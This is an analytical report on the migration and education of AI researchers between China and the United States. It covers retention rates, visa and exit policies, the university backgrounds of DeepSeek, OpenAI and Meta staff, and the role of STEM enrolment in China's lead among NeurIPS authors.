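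In 2022, the ratio of Chinese-educated authors in America to American-educated authors in China was 46 to 1. It appears to have fallen by 2025, but this is weak evidence that the flow is becoming more balanced. The 2022 sample had about 360 authors in America, of whom roughly 140 had studied in China, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies only about three American-educated authors in China. One more would have lowered the ratio to about 35 to 1. The 2025 ratio is more reliable because it is based on 40 to 50 people.

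### Jobs in China

China's retention rate rose by about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 in the next three years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the investment boom that followed cannot have caused the first, larger rise.

The Carnegie Endowment names jobs in China's AI industry and American visa restrictions as two likely causes. Sheehan and Zhuang add that China had few places to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago. Today, graduates can train leading models there without moving abroad or working in a second language. A study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford finds that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad (reported in Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*).

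Companies also look for promising candidates early to keep them from settling overseas for good, according to an analyst at Hutong Research, a consultancy, cited in China Money Network's *China's AI Talent Race* (2026). Another analyst, from the Eurasia Group, distinguishes sharply between demand for exceptional researchers and demand for graduates with basic AI skills. Good offers to exceptional researchers may therefore do little for most students on the new AI degrees.

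The effect of pay is harder to judge. Jobs that require AI skills pay a large premium over other jobs in China, but a graduate who could go to California would compare a Chinese offer with an American one.

The destinations of Chinese-educated authors give some support to the idea that jobs and doctoral places in China kept more of them at home. In 2019, 56% were in America and 7% were in other foreign countries. By 2025 the American share had dropped to between 21% and 25%, while the share in other foreign countries was 6% to 10%. If American restrictions alone had caused the drop, more of these people would probably have gone to Britain, Canada or Singapore. Pandemic travel controls complicate this inference, because they made it harder to go anywhere in the early 2020s.

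### Recruitment programmes

China's government also pays people to come back. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, disappeared from official announcements after American investigators began looking into its members in 2018. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor, the Qiming Plan, overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, was recruiting scientists and engineers in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. Recruits could receive signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home.

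The government does not publish the names or number of Qiming's recruits, so the programme's effect on AI is unknown. The best guide is Shi, Liu and Wang's study of the older programme for young scientists. Those recruits were good researchers, but as a group their output before they returned was below the top tier. Such programmes can only raise the return rate, which accounts for a small part of the rise in retention. They may still have brought back some of the professors who now supervise the much larger number of students who stay.

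### American visas and fees

The American rule with the clearest link to AI is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020. It restricts student and exchange visas for graduate students and researchers who have studied or worked at institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have since been refused visas, according to 知识分子's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026) ("Number going to study in America at a six-year low"). All three universities are strong in computing or engineering. The proclamation could also have affected the 2025 authors, many of whom chose a graduate school between 2020 and 2023.

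The United States issued 40,034 F-1 student visas to Chinese applicants between May and August 2025, 34% fewer than a year earlier, Caixin reported. US consulates suspended visa interviews for part of that period. The drop cannot have affected the 2025 retention rate, because submissions for that year's NeurIPS conference closed in May.

In July 2026 the US government issued a rule limiting foreign students' stays to the length of their course, up to four years, which is shorter than many doctorates. A federal court blocked the rule on 14 September, before it took effect, and it was still not in force in early December. 凤凰网 reported in November that the case was continuing.

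The second is a proposed fee on Optional Practical Training (OPT), the scheme that lets foreign graduates work in America for a year, or up to three years in STEM fields, before they need a work visa. Universities would pay $70,000 for each student's first application and $30,000 for an extension. They would have little reason to pay that much for a graduate to work for another employer, such as Google. In a survey by the Institute of International Education (IIE), 95% of American institutions thought foreign students would probably consider other countries if OPT did not exist.

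Reports of the fee differ. 许悦 (2026), in *抵达美国的国际学生人数骤降令科学家担忧* ("Plunge in international students arriving in the US worries scientists"), put it at $100,000 and wrote that judges had suspended it. This higher figure is the sum of the two charges, and the suspension probably refers to the limit on stays. *美国高校国际学生人数持续下降* (People's Daily, 2026), published on 4 December, still described the fee as a proposal. More than 2,200 scientists, including 31 Nobel laureates, have signed a comment opposing it.

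### Research cuts and suspicion

American universities also have less money for new doctoral students. MIT's new federal funding fell by more than 20% in a year, and its intake of graduate students was nearly 20% smaller than in 2024, 知识分子 reported. At 42 universities in the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research institutions, the number of new doctoral students fell by 11%. International applications for doctorates at the association's members fell by 21% between 2025 and 2026, according to 许悦.

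These cuts began in 2025, so most of their effect on published researchers will appear later. They may also damage recruitment for longer than a visa delay would, because a student who gets a visa still needs a funded place.

Suspicion of Chinese scholars began earlier. Sheehan and Zhuang write that from 2018 Chinese students faced long visa renewal delays and talk of a complete ban, and that prosecutors brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the American government had racially profiled them. This is good evidence that people felt unwelcome but weaker evidence that AI researchers left, because 87 of the 100 in the follow-up study stayed through those years. People with a job, a home and perhaps a green card in America have much more to lose by moving than a student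 in Beijing who is deciding whether to apply.

### How many Chinese students are in the United States

Student numbers provide a check on these explanations that does not depend on conference papers. IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) reports 254,458 Chinese students in America in 2025/26, 4% fewer than the year before and 32% below the peak of about 373,000 in 2019/20.

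| Chinese students in the United States | 2019/20 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | about 148,000 | 74,594 | −50% |
| Graduate students | about 137,000 | 114,043 | −17% |
| Graduates working under OPT | – | 61,545 | – |

The headline total includes graduates on OPT, who have finished their courses, so only about 193,000 people were still studying. Undergraduates account for most of the decline since 2019/20. The number of graduate students, the group most likely to become researchers, fell by only a sixth, which fits the finding that the number of Chinese-educated authors in America continued to grow. Chinese students have also moved towards subjects close to AI. Mathematics and computing students now make up 23.3% of Chinese students in America, while the share studying business has fallen from 29% to 10.7%, according to 虎嗅网.

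The halving of undergraduate numbers will also affect the talent studies. If a Chinese citizen who would once have gone to college in America now studies in Shanghai, a later study will count one more Chinese-origin researcher and one fewer American one, even though the person's nationality and ability are the same.

The decline may be speeding up. An early survey of more than 800 American institutions in autumn 2026 found 15% fewer international graduate students than a year earlier. But that figure covers all countries, and much of the recent fall has come from India, whose graduate student numbers dropped by 34% in 2025/26, compared with 5% for China. The number of international doctoral students still rose by 3% that year, while the number of master's students fell by 22%, so the immediate loss to research is smaller than the overall drop in students.

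### China's exit controls

China has begun to restrict departures too. The State Council's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), a regulation on leaving and entering the country, took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may" harm industrial or technological security. The regulation sets limits of six months to three years for some other exit bans but gives none for this one. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

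ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) says the ban applies when a violation "endangers" security, which is a higher bar than the regulation sets. Chinese officials say ordinary travellers have nothing to fear, and the immigration agency repeated this in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). That may well be right for tourists, but an engineer who knows how a leading model works has more reason to worry, because it is hard to tell in advance which knowledge officials will treat as controlled technology.

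Some AI researchers already face separate, less formal controls. Since early 2026, leading staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel. Some executives' spouses and children now need it too, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report of 28 September cited in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?", 2026). The requirement is not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. Officials became more worried about losing technology after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, a deal China blocked in April.

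The controls cannot explain a retention rate measured in 2025, but they will make later rates harder to interpret, because researchers who cannot leave will be counted as retained along with those who want to stay. The controls could even reduce retention among the young. Bloomberg suggested that they may force people with international ambitions to choose early in their careers, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), and students who expect to need permission to leave later have a reason to go while they are young. Researchers abroad who are thinking of returning must also consider whether they could leave again.

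American and Chinese rules affect people at different career stages. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (Li, 2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, argues that elite researchers and founders may still have the means to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. That describes American visa policy well, but China's travel controls apply first to the most valuable people.

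### Foreign researchers in China

China has had little success so far in attracting AI researchers who did not study there. In the figures above, people with a foreign first degree make up about 2% to 4% of the authors working in China, and some of them are probably Chinese citizens who went abroad for college. But the visa for scientists and the research grants that The Straits Times describes are only about two years old. Someone who moved in 2025 might not publish from a Chinese institution until 2026 or later, so the Carnegie Endowment's data show how few foreigners China had attracted before these measures and are little help in judging whether the measures work.

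The number of Americans with experience of China is also shrinking. About 11,000 Americans were studying there in 2019 and fewer than 2,000 in 2026, according to *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026). Few of them would have become AI researchers, but people who have lived in a country and speak its language are easier to recruit later.

The number of AI researchers returning to China has grown, perhaps tenfold since 2019 among NeurIPS authors, because the conference grew and both the Chinese share of its authors and the return rate rose. Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, also writes of a growing number of returnees. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) features well-known scientists, including a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. But a list of ten people from several fields cannot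 show how many others considered moving and stayed where they were.

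## Tracing the staff of DeepSeek and American laboratories to their universities

AI companies often credit several hundred people in the technical reports they publish with their models. Tracing those people to their universities covers some of the company staff missed by counts based on conference papers. DeepSeek is the best-studied case, largely because its R1 model led people to believe that a team educated entirely in China could match the best American laboratories.

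### From an author list to a career

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) combined the author lists of DeepSeek's first five papers and counted 223 people. Nine names appeared either in the R1 paper or on the website that hosts it, but not both, and they included all nine.

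Zegart and Johnston then looked up each name in the OpenAlex database, which gives every author a profile of papers, citations and institutions. Listing the institutions by date gives a rough career history. Someone who published from Peking University until 2021, from Stanford in 2022 and from DeepSeek after that would appear as China, United States, China. They found profiles for 211 people, and 201 of those profiles listed institutions.

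DeepSeek's author lists include people who are not researchers and people who have left the company. The list for V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 197 names. Of these, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance, so about a quarter were not researchers or engineers. The V4 report of April 2026 credits nearly 300 people and marks ten of them as having left, according to TechNode (2026). Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counts 391 authors across 27 papers, 25 of whom have left.

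The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added V3.2 and V4:

| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper (the "Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
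| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | 1,200 |

The percentages leave out people without known affiliations, a group that has grown from 22 to 85. If all 85 had worked abroad, 41% of the 356 authors would have spent their whole careers in China. If none had, the figure would be 65%. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range, because the people without affiliations in the first study had published very little and were probably too junior to have moved much. But the claim that more than half spent their whole careers in China is less certain than it was in 2025, when the same calculation gave a range of 50% to 60%.

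DeepSeek may well have kept most of its core staff, but the Key Team's presence on the author lists cannot prove it. The team is defined as the people credited on every paper, so nobody can join it later. Unless the definition changed, the 31 people on all seven papers are the same 31 who wrote the first five. They include Luo Fuli, whom *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) marked as having already left. Luo would then have received credit for V4 more than a year later.

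### When one profile mixes several people

Matching names is the weakest step, especially for Chinese authors. Many Chinese names written with different characters become identical in the Latin alphabet, so a database can merge several people into one profile. It can also split one person's work among several profiles.

*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested a new method for matching works by the same person, using Chinese names written in characters and in Latin letters. The method never joined the work of different people when names were in characters, but nearly 5% of its matches were wrong when they were in Latin letters. It missed about a fifth of the true matches in both cases. OpenAlex can make much worse errors, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found one profile there, under the name Xiaohong Chen, with 19,030 publications.

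The database also sometimes records the wrong institutions. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe a paper for which it listed organisations from the funding section as the author's employers. They checked their own profiles and found eight false past institutions for one and 11 for the other.

Zegart and Johnston appear to have merged different people's profiles in several of the careers they reconstructed. They place Xie Zhenda at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society, for eight years. But according to College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which is based on a search for staff members' public profiles, Xie earned a first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate at Tsinghua. Asia Times adds that Xie was an intern at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory from 2018 to 2023.

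Guo Daya's record has a similar problem. Guo earned a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in a joint programme with the same Beijing laboratory, but Zegart and Johnston's data place him at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom and at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York. OpenAlex probably confused Microsoft's laboratories. The study's list of American institutions also includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer, where people who build language models are unlikely to work.

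Merged profiles tend to give people foreign affiliations they never had, so the number who spent their whole careers in China is probably too low. Split profiles can push that number up by hiding a real period abroad. In 2025, 14 of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had never had one outside China. A year later, this was true of only ten of the 31 with known affiliations. A few may have gone abroad in the meantime, but changes in the database more likely explain most of the difference.

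Checking a sample by hand would show how common such errors are. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) did this for 100 randomly chosen machine-learning researchers and found that 96 had been matched to the right papers. Those researchers had published at leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when there were fewer Chinese authors, so the error rate for DeepSeek is probably higher. Zegart and Johnston describe using computer scripts for the matching but don't mention a check by hand.

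### American experience and citations

Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation in the first study, 31 had it for only one year. That could reflect a visiting studentship, a short research post or a single wrongly matched paper. Nine had American affiliations for five years or longer, and three of them were still in the United States. The nine include Xie and someone listed only as "B. Zhang", which is too little information to identify the person.

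About two-thirds of the 49 were in China by 2025. The update puts the share at 70% for all authors with international careers, and concludes that American institutions are training researchers who then leave. But a Chinese company's author list cannot measure how many people return. Someone who earned a doctorate in California and stayed at Google was unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper, so the list consists mainly of people who chose China. In the 2025 conference sample, which includes people in both countries, the return rate was 28%.

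The update also reports that length of stay in America did not predict who returned. Only 13 people in its data had stayed five years or more, too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

Zegart and Johnston used citations to challenge the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. The Key Team, DeepSeek's most persistent contributors, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for OpenAI's 265 o1 authors. However, the OpenAI figure covers its entire list, and DeepSeek's entire list had a median of 249. The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, without explaining the difference.

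Citations have since risen sharply, but much of the increase may not reflect experience. When a paper has 200 authors, each citation of it raises the total for all 200. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that the rapid uptake of DeepSeek's 2025 work explains part of the rise. Merged profiles also distort the figures, because they contain more papers and more institutions. That may be partly why the 80 authors with American affiliations look like the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations.

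### "Entirely educated in China"

The popular claim that DeepSeek's staff were educated in China has become broader since the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first made a version of it. Liang said in an interview that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. The Economist wrote that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. Brookings extended this to "a team entirely educated in China", but later in the same article said only that the core technical staff were largely trained there.

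R1 has 18 core contributors, and College Towns found the degrees of 12 of them. Eleven had studied only in mainland China, as far as their profiles showed. The other, Song Junxiao, took a first degree at Zhejiang University and a doctorate in Hong Kong. The Economist's statement is therefore consistent with the public record if Hong Kong counts as China, but that record doesn't show where the remaining six contributors studied.

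The claim is wrong for the company as a whole. Pan Zizheng and Liu Xingchao, who co-wrote the paper on DeepSeek-VL2, a model that handles images as well as text, earned their doctorates abroad. Pan studied at Monash University in Australia and Liu at the University of Texas at Austin.

In the Hoover figures, 46% of the authors with known affiliations had one outside China. This seems to contradict the claim much more strongly, but an affiliation is only an institution that OpenAlex connects with someone's publications, and it can come from a job, an internship or an exchange as well as a degree. Liu Zijun, who contributed to R1 and then left, took a doctorate at Tsinghua and spent time at Stanford as a visiting student, which could give Liu an American affiliation without an American degree. Conversely, someone who completed an American master's degree without publishing may have no American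 affiliation in the database.

The same Chinese institutions recur in both sources. Zegart and Johnston connected 53 authors with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, but only 18 of them directly and the rest through its many institutes and laboratories. Peking University had 21 authors, Tsinghua 16, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing ten each. Four of the 12 core contributors whom College Towns traced had studied at Peking University. Most of the 12 came from famous universities, which fits Wu's report that many DeepSeek staff had attended elite school classes. But at least one, Zhang Haowei, took a first degree at a little-known provincial institution, the Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering, before a master's degree and doctorate at Wuhan University.

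College Towns found that most of the DeepSeek team's professors it could identify had not trained in the West, contrary to what it expected. Of three supervisors at Peking University, only one had a foreign doctorate, from Tokyo, and none of the three at Tsinghua had a foreign degree. American influence came partly through Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where several DeepSeek authors trained without leaving China. Asia Times reports that the laboratory stopped taking interns from eight Chinese universities in early 2023 because of concerns about military links, so fewer students can now follow that route.

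### GPT-5 and Meta's superintelligence laboratory

American companies also employ many people who studied in China, but the published counts measure different things. The Economist counted 483 GPT-5 contributors, of whom 15%, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

That is well below the roughly 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who have a Chinese undergraduate degree. Part of the gap comes from the marketing, design and leadership staff on the GPT-5 list. But even if all 72 were researchers, their share would reach 35% only if no more than about 207 of the 483 people listed were researchers. OpenAI may hire fewer Chinese-educated people than American universities, which have many Chinese doctoral students. Missing records could also have lowered the figure, and The Economist does not say how many of the 483 it traced.

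Two lists of researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory are in circulation. One comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who named 11 new researchers when he announced the laboratory in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

The second list has 44 names, half of them labelled "from China". Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reports that it came from a social media user, who attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee. NDTV wrote that the people on it were "allegedly" working on the project. The Economist mentions only the leaked list and connects it with the June announcement, which makes the list sound more official than it was.

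| List | People | What it records | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 core contributors | 18 | Degrees, with six people unknown | 11 of 12 only in mainland China, one also in Hong Kong | College Towns |
| Authors of seven DeepSeek papers | 356 | Affiliations, with 85 people unknown | 54% of 271 never outside China | Hoover Institution |
| GPT-5 contributors | 483 | Any degree from a Chinese institution | 15% | The Economist |
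| Meta's announced recruits | 11 | Country of birth | 7 born in China | Metz and Tan |
| Meta's leaked list | 44 | "From China", undefined | Half | Neowin |

"From China" could mean place of birth, citizenship or first degree, and only the first degree is evidence about Chinese universities. According to the leaked list, 40% of the team also used to work at OpenAI. Some of them may have contributed to GPT-5 before they moved, so adding the two companies' figures could count them twice.

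After OpenAI presented an image model in a live broadcast in April 2026, social media users remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnic Chinese, 凤凰网 reports. This is weaker evidence, because ancestry does not show where someone studied.

The Meta lists show that a leading American laboratory relied heavily on people with Chinese backgrounds when it could offer enormous pay. They cannot show the proportion at Meta as a whole, because the company had picked a few dozen of the most sought-after researchers in the field. The GPT-5 list describes a large working team better, though a count of only the researchers on it would be more useful.

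### One company and the national pattern

People studied DeepSeek's staff because the company had succeeded. Chinese AI companies that failed may have hired similar graduates from the same universities, but nobody has traced their staff in this way. DeepSeek's example therefore shows that a mostly Chinese-educated team can build a leading model, but not that such teams do better than others.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, took his doctorate in America and turned down opportunities there to return to China, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has ranked alongside the main OpenAI and Anthropic models. Someone who studied Moonshot's founder instead of DeepSeek's might conclude that an American doctorate was essential to building such a model.

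The national data are a better guide than DeepSeek's staff, and they are enough to show that China relies on researchers it educated itself. More than three-quarters of the NeurIPS authors who worked in China in 2025 had a Chinese first degree and no foreign graduate degree, by the earlier calculation from the Carnegie Endowment's figures.

DeepSeek is also too small to reveal much about the effect of STEM enrolment. Its 356 authors are equal in number to about a tenth of the undergraduates Tsinghua admits in one year. Even if a much smaller share of Chinese students studied STEM, the country's best universities could have staffed the company many times over.

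## How much of the lead the enrolment gap explains

China has tens of thousands of AI researchers, so DeepSeek's few hundred authors may not be representative of the whole country. Nationally, the enrolment gap explains almost none of the rise in China's numbers after 2019. It helps explain why they are now so high, though probably not as much as The Economist's wording suggests.

### Timing

About 40% of Chinese graduates took STEM degrees in both 2013 and 2020. Those years suit a comparison of the 2019 and 2025 NeurIPS conferences, because an author who publishes at 27 usually finished a first degree about five years earlier, in 2014 or 2020. Between the two conferences, the share of authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 29% to 51% in The Economist's sample and to 57% in the Carnegie Endowment's. A constant STEM share cannot have caused that rise by itself.

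Many authors are older than 27, so China's emphasis on STEM might have taken longer to show. Older figures make this unlikely. According to *S&E first university degrees, by selected Western or Asian country and field*, an American statistical table, science and engineering made up 56% of China's first degrees in 2004. By 2020 the share was 47%, on the figures in NCSES's *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education*. Both percentages use the wide definition, which includes the social sciences. China's share was therefore falling while many of today's researchers were at school or university. (The older table gives 73% for 2000 and 59% for 2001, but a drop that sudden looks more like a change of classification than a change in what students chose.)

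University expansion could account for a good part of the growth in AI authors with a Chinese first degree in the decade before 2019. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reports that Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo found a nearly tenfold increase in such authors at NeurIPS over that decade. If authorship lags graduation by five years, the matching rise in science and engineering graduates was almost threefold, from about 534,000 in 2003 to 1.56 million in 2013. The number of these degrees then grew more slowly, rising by only 19% between 2014 and 2020.

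### Authors per STEM graduate

In 2025, authors with a Chinese first degree outnumbered those with an American one by 4.4 to 1. China also had 4.4 times as many STEM graduates as the United States in 2020, counting all levels from diplomas to doctorates. These ratios match by coincidence, so the match is not strong support for the enrolment explanation. In 2019 the ratio of authors was only 1.45 to 1, although China's advantage in graduates was much the same.

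It is more informative to split the ratio of authors into two parts:

ratio of authors = ratio of graduates × ratio of authors per graduate

NCSES reports the number of first degrees awarded each year from 2011 to 2020, using the wide definition. The table matches each conference with the students who graduated five years earlier.

| Conference | Chinese to American authors | Chinese to American graduates | Authors per graduate, China relative to US |
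|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.45 | 2.25 (2014) | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 2.61 | 2.28 (2017) | 1.14 |
| 2025 | 4.38 | 2.20 (2020) | 2.00 |

From 2019 to 2025, the ratio of Chinese to American graduates fell slightly, while the ratio of Chinese to American NeurIPS authors tripled. A Chinese graduate was about two-thirds as likely as an American one to be a NeurIPS author in 2019, and twice as likely in 2025.

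A longer lag makes little difference. If authors typically finished their first degrees eight years before the conference, the relevant years are 2011 and 2017. For 2011, ITIF gives 1.39 million Chinese degrees and 653,341 American ones, a ratio of 2.1. By 2017 the ratio was 2.3. That increase would have raised the ratio of authors from 1.45 to about 1.56.

Growth within each country shows the same thing. Chinese-educated authors accounted for 29% of the conference's 1,428 papers in 2019, the equivalent of 414 papers. In 2025 they accounted for 57% of 5,823, the equivalent of 3,319 papers, or eight times as many. The number of graduates grew by a factor of 1.2, so output per graduate rose almost sevenfold. For the United States, the total rose from the equivalent of 286 papers to 757, and output per graduate roughly doubled. Much of the growth in both countries reflects the larger conference.

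Leaving out the social sciences changes the estimates but probably not the upward trend. Under this narrower definition, China had 3.4 STEM bachelor's degrees for every American one, so a Chinese graduate was about 1.3 times as likely as an American graduate to be an author in 2025. If the ratio of degrees was similar in 2014, a Chinese graduate was about 0.4 times as likely in 2019.

### What if China had America's STEM share?

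A constant share can still support a high level. The narrow bachelor's figures split the 2025 ratio of authors into three factors:

4.4 ≈ 1.6 (STEM share) × 2.1 (all bachelor's graduates) × 1.3 (authors per graduate)

By this calculation, the STEM share accounts for roughly a third of China's lead as the place where authors studied, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions of different factors can be added. But it assumes that the extra STEM students are as likely as the others to become researchers, so a third is probably too high.

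China's lead in where researchers work is much narrower, 41% of authors to 34%, so it is more sensitive to any one cause. If 25% of Chinese bachelor's graduates had taken STEM degrees, as in the United States, instead of 40%, China would have had 37.5% fewer STEM graduates. How many authors it would have lost depends on how many able students chose STEM only because the share was high. About 39% of the authors in the 2025 sample had studied in China and still worked there, and about 13% had studied there but worked in America. The table shows the effect of removing part of both groups and leaving everyone else in place.

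| Chinese-educated authors lost | Left in China | Left in the US |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 34 |
| 11% | 37 | 33 |
| 27% | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 37.5% | 26 | 29 |

*Both columns are percentages of the actual 2025 total.*

If China's number of authors fell in proportion to its STEM graduates, by 37.5%, the United States would lead. If nine in ten potential leading researchers chose STEM when the STEM share was high and eight in ten when it was low, the loss would be 11% and China would still lead. The true loss is probably nearer to 11%, because the most able pupils mostly choose science already and the state would still have filled its doctoral places. The STEM share may well account for a few points of China's lead, but probably not all of it.

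Retention had a larger effect. If only 37% of Chinese-educated authors had worked in China in 2025, as in 2019, China's share would have been about 23%, and America would have led by at least 11 points. China's actual lead is so narrow that several causes can each look decisive, which is a good reason to give more weight to the ones that changed.

### Countries with many STEM students and few AI authors

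A broad base of STEM students is not enough to make a country a leader in AI research. India awarded 2.47 million science and engineering first degrees in 2020, half a million more than China, but ranked below third in The Economist's count of lead authors by workplace. South Korea came third with 244, so India had at most 244. The table combines this count with NCSES data on degrees.

| Country | Narrow STEM share of first degrees, 2020 | Doctorates per 100 first degrees in science and engineering | 2025 lead authors per 100,000 of those first degrees |
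|---|---|---|---|
| China | 39% | 2.2 | 109 |
| Germany | 33% | 8.5 | at most 147 |
| South Korea | 32% | 5.8 | 174 |
| India | 31% | 0.7 | under 10 |
| Mexico | 27% | – | under 75 |
| United States | 24% | 4.6 | 201 |

India's weakness comes after the bachelor's degree. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India produces more AI-relevant bachelor's graduates than the United States but not more doctorates, while China produces more of both. India's best graduates have also tended to leave. ThePrint reported that in 2019, 12% of the most elite AI researchers had studied in India, slightly more than had studied in China, but almost none worked in India. By 2022, about a fifth of Indian-educated authors had stayed. India's share of top researchers has since fallen by two percentage points, and the Carnegie Endowment found no Indian institution in its top ranking in either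 2022 or 2025.

Iran and Russia also have STEM shares above 30%, but neither matches South Korea's number of lead authors. Emigration partly explains Iran's shortfall. Among Iranians who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2020 and 2023, 92% intended to stay there, according to NCSES's *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness*. Russia is harder to interpret because war and sanctions have disrupted its research since 2022.

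Germany shows that awarding many doctorates is not enough to lead in AI researchers either. It awards almost four times as many doctorates per first degree as China does, but far more of them are in the natural sciences and mathematics than in computing. European countries also keep fewer of their AI researchers, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the Carnegie Endowment's top ranking in 2025.

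South Korea has done well with an undergraduate base that barely grew. Its science and engineering first degrees rose by 4% between 2011 and 2020, while its doctorates rose by 49%. The share of top researchers who had studied there was 2% in both 2019 and 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The larger gains came later. KAIST, the country's leading science university, climbed twelve places to become the third-largest producer of top AI researchers in 2025. South Korea is now the fourth-largest workplace for these researchers, according to 이 (2026) in the Seoul newspaper article *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상*. In a study of 31 countries, interface found that 27% of South Korea's AI workers specialised in advanced deep learning.

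Singapore's rise depends on two universities. The National University of Singapore moved from 25th to 13th in the Carnegie ranking, and Nanyang Technological University moved from 29th to 16th. As recently as 2022, MacroPolo found that Singapore was one of the worst places in the region at keeping the AI researchers it trained. A country of six million people cannot have changed that by enrolling more STEM students, so hiring and research money are more likely causes.

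These countries differ in wealth, language and politics as well as education, and six or seven cases are too few to isolate one cause. But small countries can produce many researchers per graduate, while India produces few at home despite its huge number of graduates. China combines a large number of graduates with many doctoral places and plenty of jobs.

### What changed after 2019

The share of authors working in China rose from 11% to 41%. The share who had studied in China almost doubled, and so did the proportion of those China-educated authors who worked there, so the two changes contributed about equally to the rise.

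Doctoral expansion explains part of the increase in Chinese-educated authors. According to NCSES, China awarded 34,440 science and engineering doctorates in 2015 and 53,385 in 2022, a rise of 55%, while the American number rose by 12%. If the number of authors had grown in proportion to doctorates, the ratio of Chinese-educated to American-educated authors would have risen from 1.45 to about 2.0, well short of the actual 4.4. The real effect of doctoral expansion is probably larger, because students publish before they graduate and doctoral places in AI have probably grown faster than the average across fields. In engineering and computing together, China now awards about 30,000 doctorates a year and the United States about 15,000, according to the National Science Board. More doctoral places in China also let students stay there, so this explanation overlaps with retention.

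Research funding is harder to separate from the other causes, because it pays for doctoral students and their supervisors. China's total spending on research and development passed America's for the first time in 2024, by $1.028 trillion to $1.009 trillion after adjusting for prices. Most of that money has nothing to do with AI. Spending also rose gradually across all fields, which does not easily explain why the share of Chinese-educated authors jumped by 18 percentage points in three years.

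The timing of China's lead fits a deliberate push into AI better than it fits the enrolment gap. The government published a national AI strategy in 2017, and students who started doctorates soon afterwards would have been publishing by 2022. Ruihan Huang, one of MacroPolo's lead authors, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that China had expanded its AI courses while building "an AI industry to absorb that talent". In WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, Damien Ma made a similar argument, citing more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes added since 2018, over 300 of them at elite universities.

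Huang is probably right about the industry, but the new courses cannot have contributed much to the lead by 2022, since nobody had yet graduated with the AI degree. (The figure of 2,000 must also include related subjects such as data science.) Jobs are a better explanation, because companies can hire people who studied mathematics or electronics. In 2026 Ma still described China's AI industry as "formidable" and cited pay at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot as part of the attraction, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). But DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, so any effect of jobs before then must have come from older employers such as Alibaba and Tencent.

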